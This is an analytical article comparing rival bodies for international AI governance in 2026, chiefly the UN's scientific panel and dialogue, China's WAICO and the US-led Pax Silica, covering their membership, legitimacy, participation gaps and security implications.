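# Rival Platforms for International AI Governance and Their Effect on Security

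## The bodies that claim a role in governing AI

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and diplomatic forums through which states try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. It covers questions such as how to test powerful models before release, who may buy advanced chips, and how poorer countries can obtain computing power and training. Groups of governments made their first broad statements on AI in 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich economies, and the Group of 20 (G20) large economies each adopted principles for it. These efforts sped up after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

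In late 2026, states that want international rules for AI can turn to several bodies, none of which has general authority over AI. The United Nations (UN) has a scientific panel and a dialogue for all its members. China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition formed in December 2025 to work on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Older, mostly Western clubs and networks work alongside these three.

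Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that no multilateral institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance, and that most lack the means to constrain the states and companies that lead in AI. It is disputed whether states set up rival bodies because they have none that they all accept, and whether this rivalry makes the world less secure. Both questions depend on who belongs to which body and what each body can do.

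| Platform | Who may join | What it does | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and UN Dialogue | Panel: 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints. Dialogue: all 193 UN member states | The Panel reports on the science of AI; the Dialogue is a forum for discussing policy | No |
| WAICO | States that sign its founding agreement; 38 by November 2026 | Cooperation on AI development and governance, with a focus on poorer countries | Members, to the founding agreement; its published aims contain no rules for AI developers |
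| Pax Silica | States that the US and its partners admit; 25 signatories by August 2026 | Joint work on securing supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | No |
| OECD and its Global Partnership on AI | OECD members, and other states that adhere to the principles | Principles, policy advice, shared research | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, and states that support the process | A code of conduct for advanced AI and a framework for companies to report on their practices | No |
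| Council of Europe convention | Council members and other states that sign | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, the states that ratify it |
| Network of safety institutes | Governments with a testing body, by agreement among the members | Shared methods for testing advanced models | No |
| Summit series | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges | No |

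The Council of Europe convention is the only entry that places legal duties about AI itself on states. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU). The convention's final text, which went to the Council's ministers in May 2024, allows non-member states to sign (Council of Europe, 2024). However, the treaty binds only states that ratify it, so it cannot reach a developer whose government does not join.

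WAICO rests on a different sort of treaty, which sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation is still being formed. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on November 10 that China had become the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement domestically.

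Legal force is a poor guide to practical effect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Pax Silica declaration is nonbinding. Yet the US State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed trusted shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. The Hiroshima Process has a reporting framework that officials updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders left it out of the texts they adopted a month later. Safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, have technical staff but cannot issue orders. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, found that approaches to classifying risk remained uneven.

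### Representative bodies and recognised bodies

People who call for "a global body for AI" may mean a representative body or a recognised one. A representative body is open to all states and gives states from every region a real say. A recognised body is one that the leading AI powers and most other states accept as the place where a matter is decided.

The UN Dialogue is close to representative, but its authority is not recognised. Tanner and colleagues count its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international meeting on AI to include every UN member. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attended. The United States took part only at the working level, through a White House adviser. The Panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies, arguing that this would politicise their evidence. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session,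 in New York in May 2027. Governments went to Geneva to talk, and no one expected the meeting to decide what AI developers may release.

The clearest example of the opposite case, a body that is recognised but not representative, comes from outside AI. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and holding a veto, and whole regions have no permanent seat. Many governments resent this. Yet all UN members have agreed under the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and both the great powers and most other states treat it as the body that can authorise sanctions or the use of force.

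No AI body has that standing. The closest equivalent is the direct dialogue on AI that the two leading powers, the United States and China, announced on September 26, 2026. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, describes it as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around their technological contest. The other 191 UN members have no seat in the dialogue, and it is unknown whether they would accept its results.

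WAICO is harder to classify. Its founders present it as inclusive, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it China's answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer and formerly colonised countries. The invitation extends to rivals, and in November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cited a South China Morning Post report. But The Business Times noted in October that no G7 or EU country had signed. Open membership meets half of the definition of a representative body. The other half, a real say for every region, depends on which countries join and how much influence members other than the host have. Pax Silica meets neither definition and does not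 try to meet the first, because it is meant to select its partners.

The strongest argument for representation is the one UN Secretary-General António Guterres made at the Shanghai conference that followed WAICO's founding, that "every nation needs a seat at the table" because the technology will shape everyone's future. The strongest argument for recognition is that the industry is concentrated in two countries. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN Panel's first report, the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had roughly 15 percent. If either government ignores a rule, the rule will not reach much of the activity it was meant to cover, however many other states voted for it.

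### Overlapping bodies and the choice among them

Scholars of international relations use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with none ranked above the others. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica at the coalition's June 2026 summit in Washington, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Like every other member state, it also has a seat in the UN Dialogue. No rule determines which of these has priority if one asks Kazakhstan to share a technology that another wants it to guard. The question is mostly theoretical so far because the commitments are soft, but it would become practical if Pax Silica's partners agreed on firm controls over what their members may pass on.

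The term is a neutral description of an arrangement. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, for instance, treats attempts to consolidate AI governance as premature and the current diversity of efforts as beneficial.

A regime complex makes forum shopping possible, the practice of taking a matter to whichever body is most likely to give the answer one wants. Iran's conduct at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November 2026, fits the pattern. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian foreign ministry official used the meeting to call for affordable, non-discriminatory access to AI models and computing power. The official also condemned technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Iranian phrase for sanctions. Iran could expect sympathy from WAICO's members, but not from the participants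 in Pax Silica, who want to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors.

Iran can make the same complaint at the UN, where the United States can answer it, so its choice of Beijing does not prove that it meant to avoid a reply. Whatever the motive, when no body ranks above the others, a state refused by one can raise the question in another and collect endorsements where they are easy to get.

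### The 2024 count of who took part

The best-known measure of unequal participation is a count in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its writers, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, were experts whom the Secretary-General had brought together in October 2023 and who served in a personal capacity. They took seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and asked which states had joined each:

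- the OECD's AI principles of 2019
- the G20's AI principles of 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, 2022 to 2024
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration of 2022
- the G7 ministers' statement of 2023
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in 2023
- the Seoul ministerial declaration, from the second summit in 2024

Seven states were parties to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were parties to none and 21 to just one, so 139 of the UN's 193 members, or 72 percent, had joined at most one. Participation varied widely by region. The states in none of the initiatives included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, and one of the 23 in the Eastern European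 group. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states had joined at least one.

The figure of 118 deserves more weight than the figure of seven. The sample included a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 states could have issued, so at most seven states could have endorsed all seven documents. The figure of 118 depends much less on the choice of sample, but it does depend on a strict definition of taking part. A state counted only if it had itself endorsed a document, and membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The count also left out the UN's own work, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI that same year. Endorsement of the main documents is a fair proxy for early influence over the agenda but a poor guide to influence since.

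The Advisory Body called the clubs' selectivity understandable while governments were still experimenting, but argued that global representation would matter more as the field matured. It noted that several of the clubs accept new adherents, but doubted that enough states would join quickly enough. It expected its survey of the field to be out of date within months.

Every UN member can now take part in a dialogue on AI that did not exist in 2024. Outside the UN, two new groupings, WAICO and Pax Silica, have drawn in states from the regions that were most often absent. Laos and Pakistan were among the states that signed on to WAICO at the July ceremony, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were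 among those that joined Pax Silica in June. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that 35 countries have signed a separate, looser statement on AI opportunity.

The 118 is no longer a reliable current figure, but WAICO alone could not have closed the gap. At least three of its 38 signatories, China, Russia and Indonesia, are G20 members and were already in the 2024 sample. Even if the other 35 had all been among the 118, 83 states would have remained. The choice facing newcomers has changed more. In 2024 a government outside the clubs could try to join them or wait for the UN. It can now also join a body that China hosts or a coalition that the United States leads, and China and the United States each have their own reasons for wanting it as a member.

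### Two meanings of security

Arguments about these bodies often appeal to security, which can mean two things that need separate treatment. The first is protection from dangers that cross borders, such as accidents with systems that many countries use, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding such events. The second is stability between states, which face danger from one another if AI feeds an arms competition, makes a crisis harder to manage or makes war more likely.

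The Advisory Body had both stability and protection in mind when it argued that AI governance must be global. It wanted to preserve stability by averting "AI arms races", and to improve protection by detecting and responding to incidents that spread across several jurisdictions.

Governments are less careful, and each platform's sponsor uses the word "security" in its own way. On November 15, 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed a declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They affirmed that economic security is fundamental to national security and pledged to protect technologies whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that the declaration uses the term "super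 intelligence" because President Donald Trump has ordered the US government to use that name for AI. The signatories are mainly concerned with relative power, which fits the second meaning of security, although they also mention misuse. Xi warned in Shanghai against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times read as a rebuke of American policy.

The same measure can improve security in one way and harm it in another. If a group of states stops selling advanced chips to a rival, the ban may keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. It may also persuade the rival that it is about to fall behind militarily, so that it speeds up its own programme and tests less. That would be a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and they respond in kind. Similarly, if two rivals' safety institutes exchange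 findings about a model that can help design a pathogen, both countries can better guard against an accident, but each also learns something about how far the other has advanced.

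## The case for one universal forum at the United Nations

Supporters of a single UN forum argue that rules for the most advanced AI systems will be widely followed only if the governments subject to them helped make them. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, but people almost everywhere use them. In the supporters' view, a club of countries cannot get the consent of all those governments because it chooses its own members.

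### The argument from legitimacy

Guterres made the case when he opened the UN Dialogue in Geneva on July 6, 2026. According to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, he argued that safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, while a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". He wanted common baselines for frontier (most capable) systems and common methods for verifying their risks. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, argued that AI is the UN's business because the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

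Many developing countries also favour one universal forum, because they fear dependence. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that states with nothing to trade must wait for computing power and standards from the existing clubs, and that those that get them do so on terms they cannot set. Schoemaker works for the UN's own university and is hardly neutral, but governments have made the same complaint. In July, Uruguay's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said the next divide would increasingly be about "access to the capacity to shape technology".

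Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026) compares these countries' interest in a UN process on AI with two other campaigns, one for a UN tax convention and one for a platform where indebted states can organise as borrowers. In both campaigns, governments are trying to correct arrangements that richer countries designed without them. On AI, they hope to take part before the arrangements are settled.

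Oweke warns that if they fail, exclusive clubs would go on making the rules while national laws multiplied. With no credible centre to coordinate them, fragmentation would turn into "normative competition", in which states try to spread their own models of governance because each country that adopts a model gives the state behind it a lasting strategic or commercial advantage. Oweke expects India, Brazil and Indonesia to join the United States, China and the EU in this contest. More than eighty countries are already working on AI strategies or laws, and systems that cross their borders could behave inconsistently and escape clear accountability.

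Oweke made this forecast before the Geneva session, and the legitimacy argument behind it is stronger for some rules than for others. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) acknowledged that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. They argued that the UN's advantage is its universal membership, and cited an ITU finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. Those countries' consent matters a great deal for rules on how hospitals, schools and police forces use AI, because their own officials would have to apply them, but much less for rules on how a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains its next model.

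### From the Compact to the Panel

The UN's current arrangements for AI governance date from September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology, by consensus. In it, member states decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, as the High-Level Advisory Body had recommended. They then spent eleven months negotiating the terms.

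The hardest argument was over who would control the scientists on the Panel. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the Panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Contrary to the usual expectation, the states with the least AI expertise wanted more political control, presumably because they doubted that an independent expert body would represent them.

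On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Secretary-General recommends 40 Panel members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year the Panel presents one summary report at the Dialogue, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which donors must make public.

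No state called for a vote. At the same meeting, the United States was the only state to oppose a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the UN press release, so it was willing to dissent. Its attitude hardened quickly. It spoke against the UN's role at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, it demanded a recorded vote in the Assembly on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees.

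The Assembly appointed the Panel on February 12 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). Another 72 members did not vote. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, a Russian expert whom it accused of close ties to state institutions.

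The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the Panel went far beyond the UN's remit and expertise, AP reported. She objected to how the UN had chosen the members, and said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The UN picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. The complaint that the UN was trying to regulate is also wrong about the Panel, which has no power to set rules or enforce standards, as UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains.

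The American worry makes more sense if it is about where the process leads. Oweke, who supports the process, lists a negotiated outcome and a treaty among the possible next steps. A government that wants neither has a reason to object early, while the bodies are still weak.

### The Panel's first report and its independence

The Panel released its preliminary report on July 1, less than five months after its appointment, and the UN (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. In the preliminary report, the Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, presented the findings in Geneva and told delegates that there are still no technical guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws.

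His fellow co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, gave an example that a panel drawn from the leading AI powers might well have missed. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This is some of the best evidence for wide membership, because the error is dangerous and American and Chinese developers have little commercial reason to look for it.

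Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden were less satisfied. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), pointed out that the Panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation built on technology wealth) without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published its members' individual interests. They saw no evidence of capture, but thought the Panel was asking for trust that climate scientists had to earn.

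Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what those systems can do. The Panel's mandate, set out in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), includes documenting scientific disagreements, but Tucker and colleagues found that the report smoothed these into a consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". That note is hard to reconcile with Ressa's assurance in Geneva that the report was the minimum on which all 40 members agreed.

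The criticism about money and interests can probably be addressed. Resolution 79/325 already requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and to keep doing so once appointed, so the missing step is to publish the disclosures. Reliance on developers' evidence is harder to fix because the companies hold most of that evidence.

The Panel is in one respect more independent of governments than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Resolution 79/325 does not give them that right over the AI Panel's text, though Tucker and colleagues think it unclear whether governments will filter it in other ways. Governments still control the Panel's future, since the Assembly appoints its members and can end its mandate.

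The Panel also works much faster than its climate counterpart, the IPCC, whose assessment cycle takes six to seven years. CFR calls that cycle infamously long but credits it with allowing extensive review of drafts. An annual report on AI is more useful to ministers but also more likely to contain mistakes.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

The Dialogue's organisers began consulting in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries get the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

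The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so the ranking does not predict how 193 states would vote. The two priorities also overlap. Ressa told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit these systems, and a country that gains that ability improves both its capacity and its safety. Still, the ranking suggests how a forum that gives every government equal weight will spend its time, and the Geneva session bore this out.

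Three international lawyers reached a similar view from the national statements. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), they noted that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The common theme was access to the technology, which the lawyers thought was the topic most likely to lead to real commitments.

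Work has begun on some of those commitments. More than twenty states have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network, and Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. But the fund is still a proposal, and the UN found no new money for the Panel or the Dialogue.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 national delegations attended, with more than 60 ministers among them. About thirty member states were therefore absent, although Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 sat at the same table. Schoemaker explains that a seat can be of little use in practice because some governments cannot afford to send anyone and some ministries lack the expertise to form a position. An open forum helps those states only if someone also pays for the travel and training.

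The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging convergence listed in the co-chairs' summary. First, AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills persist. Third, human rights, and children's safety in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them. Few governments would dispute these points, which limits their value as a guide to action.

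The low rank of the American delegation is a more serious problem for the UN's supporters, because the country with most of the world's AI computing power treated the meeting as minor. But Washington has not refused all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported a State Department official's position in June, and the distinction in its headline leaves room for a forum that shares evidence about accidents and misuse, but not for one that writes standards. The Dialogue's present mandate is for the first kind of forum.

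### What the process can produce, and by when

The UN process can produce scientific assessments, summaries of discussion and, after 2027, an agreed list of priorities, but not negotiated rules. The closest it comes to negotiation is requiring the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priority areas for international AI governance.

Camelli and de Mooij go much further, proposing a Global AI Governance Roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They cite climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness as precedents, where they say progress came only once states combined scattered initiatives into a single agreement. But they also describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, so their roadmap would need a new decision from the Assembly.

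Even if states negotiated a text, the UN would have no means of enforcing it on a company or a great power. Schoemaker proposes peer review, in which states examine one another's conduct in public. The UN does this for human rights through its Universal Periodic Review, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does something similar for economic policy. Schoemaker argues that such reviews have changed behaviour without binding authority. But they depend on governments accepting questions, and the United States has given no sign that it would do so on AI.

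The calendar is slow compared with the technology. In Geneva, ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin defended the UN's record by comparing it with the internet, which had been spreading for a decade before the UN held a world summit on it. This time, she said, the UN was ready three years after generative AI went mainstream. But it was ready only to hold a discussion. A decision on whether to negotiate anything must wait for the review of the Compact, when the Assembly may also renew, change or close both bodies.

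Sources differ on when that review will take place. Tanner and colleagues expected it to coincide with the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027. Schoemaker put it in 2027, and Oweke between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke's range is right, because resolution 79/325 assigns the review to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. Holding the review in May 2027 would also disrupt the order of work, because the New York co-chairs' consultations are meant to feed into it.

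The Panel will enter the review in a more secure position than the Dialogue. The Panel's members serve until February 11, 2029, regardless of political changes. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue annually, but it made arrangements only for the 2026 meeting in Geneva and the 2027 meeting in New York, and deferred the question of whether to continue it until the review. A new Secretary-General will also take office on January 1, 2027, before the review, and may care less about AI than Guterres, who has promoted the subject since 2017.

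### The vote of November 2026

Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August doubted that the autumn Assembly would achieve anything substantive unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. At a Security Council meeting in September, the two countries were no closer to agreement. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation and accused certain major powers of protecting a monopoly.

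Russia drafted the Assembly's one new text on the subject. On November 24 the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions, approved the draft, which supports the Panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft affirms the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI, calls for developing countries to have wider access to the technology and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it. The full Assembly is due to take it up in December, and it will pass if countries vote the same way.

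CNews attributed Western opposition mainly to the passages on sharing technology. That explanation should be treated with caution, because CNews and 72news.ru both relied on Russian diplomats and quoted no opponents. Western governments may have objected to the sponsors as much as to the wording. European governments that had backed the Panel in February had no obvious reason to turn against it by November, but many would have been reluctant to endorse a Russian text.

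Even so, the vote count is awkward for the UN's supporters. The Assembly created the two bodies without a vote in August 2025, but fifteen months later fewer than half of the UN's members backed a resolution to support them. The co-chairs of the New York session will have to seek common understandings among the same governments.

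## The case for an open organisation built on sovereignty and development

Like the UN's supporters, the governments behind WAICO object that a few countries write the rules for a technology everyone will use. But instead of waiting for 193 governments to negotiate, they founded an organisation with whichever states were willing to sign. China argues that any sovereign state should be able to join, whatever its political system, and that members should work first on development, meaning the spread of computing power, skills and useful applications to countries that lack them.

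### Admission by shared values

China objects to clubs that choose their members by political values, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty is a clear example of one. In its preamble, the parties recognise an interest in extending their cooperation to other states that share the same values. A state outside the Council that took no part in the drafting can join only if every existing party consents and the Council's ministers then invite it.

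That condition is reasonable for a human rights treaty, since a government that rejects the rights would only weaken it. It is harder to justify for AI governance as a whole. Hospitals need reliable diagnostic models, and faulty ones could harm patients, whatever the country's political system. If most AI forums apply a test of values, many governments lose their say on matters where values are not in dispute.

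In November, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), published in China's state-run Economic Daily, made the wider case that governance lags far behind the technology, is badly fragmented and seriously under-represents developing countries. The UN's 2024 count of participation supports the last claim. The claim about fragmentation is awkward because China had just added another organisation.

The argument about access is stronger. A code of conduct for developers does little for a government whose country has none, and the governments that wrote to the UN before the Geneva meeting ranked capacity-building first. China can supply much of what these governments want, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it argues for. That is a reason to look closely at the terms, but these governments' need is still real.

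The appeal to sovereignty gives a small state the same standing as a large one, but it also lets each government decide how to use AI at home without outside criticism. WAICO's founders include Belarus and Myanmar, whose governments have jailed large numbers of their opponents. An organisation that respects its members' domestic choices can help them protect themselves from foreign suppliers, but it offers little to a citizen whose own police misuse facial recognition.

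### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai signing

Xi set out the principles behind WAICO in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under the initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries from developing AI, and asked suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also wanted humans to keep control of AI, and major powers to be prudent about using it for military purposes.

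In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. That position now looks inconvenient, because WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN and the General Assembly has never voted on it. China did work through the Assembly first. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, but the resolution created no institution.

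Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body on July 26, 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented the proposal as part of an effort to make AI development and governance open, inclusive and equitable. On the same day, the Chinese government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It covered infrastructure, data, energy use and technical standards, and it backed the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, which received their terms of reference a month later. Its safety proposals were fairly specific. They included a system to test and evaluate AI risks, and they called for governments to share information about threats and respond to emergencies together.

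Xi raised the subject himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on November 1, 2025. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China was stepping up preparations for the organisation by June 17, 2026, when officials in Beijing presented a white paper on global governance. The signing followed a month later.

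China therefore needed just under a year to go from a proposal to a signed treaty. UN members spent almost as long negotiating the terms of a panel and a two-day annual meeting. The comparison is unfair to the UN, which had to satisfy all its members, while China had to satisfy only the states that wanted to join WAICO. Still, it shows why a government that wants help soon might prefer WAICO to the UN.

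The agreement attracted far fewer governments than the conference around it. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended between July 17 and 20. Representatives of 29 states had signed the agreement the day before the conference opened. Guterres attended the ceremony, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. His goodwill helps China present the organisation as a partner of the UN, but it doesn't commit the UN's members to anything.

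### The founding members

RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) named all the first signatories:

| Region | States that signed on July 16, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
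| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa hold competitive elections, so the organisation is not a club of autocracies. Brazil and South Africa have also often disagreed with Beijing. Five members belong to the G20 (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa), and four members are among the world's seven most populous countries.

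Nine more states had signed by November 9, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He said China would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South and welcome more members. With Togo and Sudan, at least twelve of the 54 states in the UN's African group now belong. This is a real gain for the region with the lowest participation in 2024, although four out of five UN members remain outside WAICO.

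WAICO's members appear to want different things from it. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, yet his government had already joined Pax Silica. Russia has been more measured, and it also promotes its approach to AI through the UN Dialogue, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). When Russia accepted the agreement in November, the state broadcaster repeated a foreign ministry spokeswoman's earlier remark that AI would be a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Russia seems to value WAICO partly as a favour to China.

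No member of the G7 or the EU has joined WAICO, and neither has India. The G7's absence was predictable, but India's is more damaging because WAICO presents itself as an answer to the Global South, and India is the world's most populous country and has long claimed to speak for developing states. India does not object to the general message, since it backed Russia's draft resolution at the UN in November, nine days after signing a Pax Silica declaration. Its absence probably has more to do with its long rivalry with China, which includes a disputed border, than with any objection to WAICO's aims.

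### What the agreement provides

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, under the agreement WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and put people at the centre. Beijing also uses the quoted phrase for the Belt and Road.

Klerk, a Russian business site that covered the agreement after Russia's foreign ministry published it, reports that WAICO will rely on the UN as the central platform. It lists WAICO's tasks as helping countries exchange experience and technology, aligning national AI strategies, starting joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry, medicine and other fields. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists widening access to AI technologies and services and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

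Most of these tasks would suit a development agency. The exception is aligning national strategies, which could matter a great deal. Many members are still writing their first AI laws, and if they adopt common definitions and technical standards, the countries and companies that drafted them will have an advantage for years. China is the member best able to draft them.

China's government is also the depositary of the agreement, so it keeps the original text and receives other states' notices that they accept it. This is clerical work and gives China no additional vote. The rules on governing organs, voting, funding and members' duties matter much more, because they will determine whether a state such as Lesotho can influence the organisation or only attend its meetings. Neither the Chinese ministry nor Klerk described these rules in their summaries.

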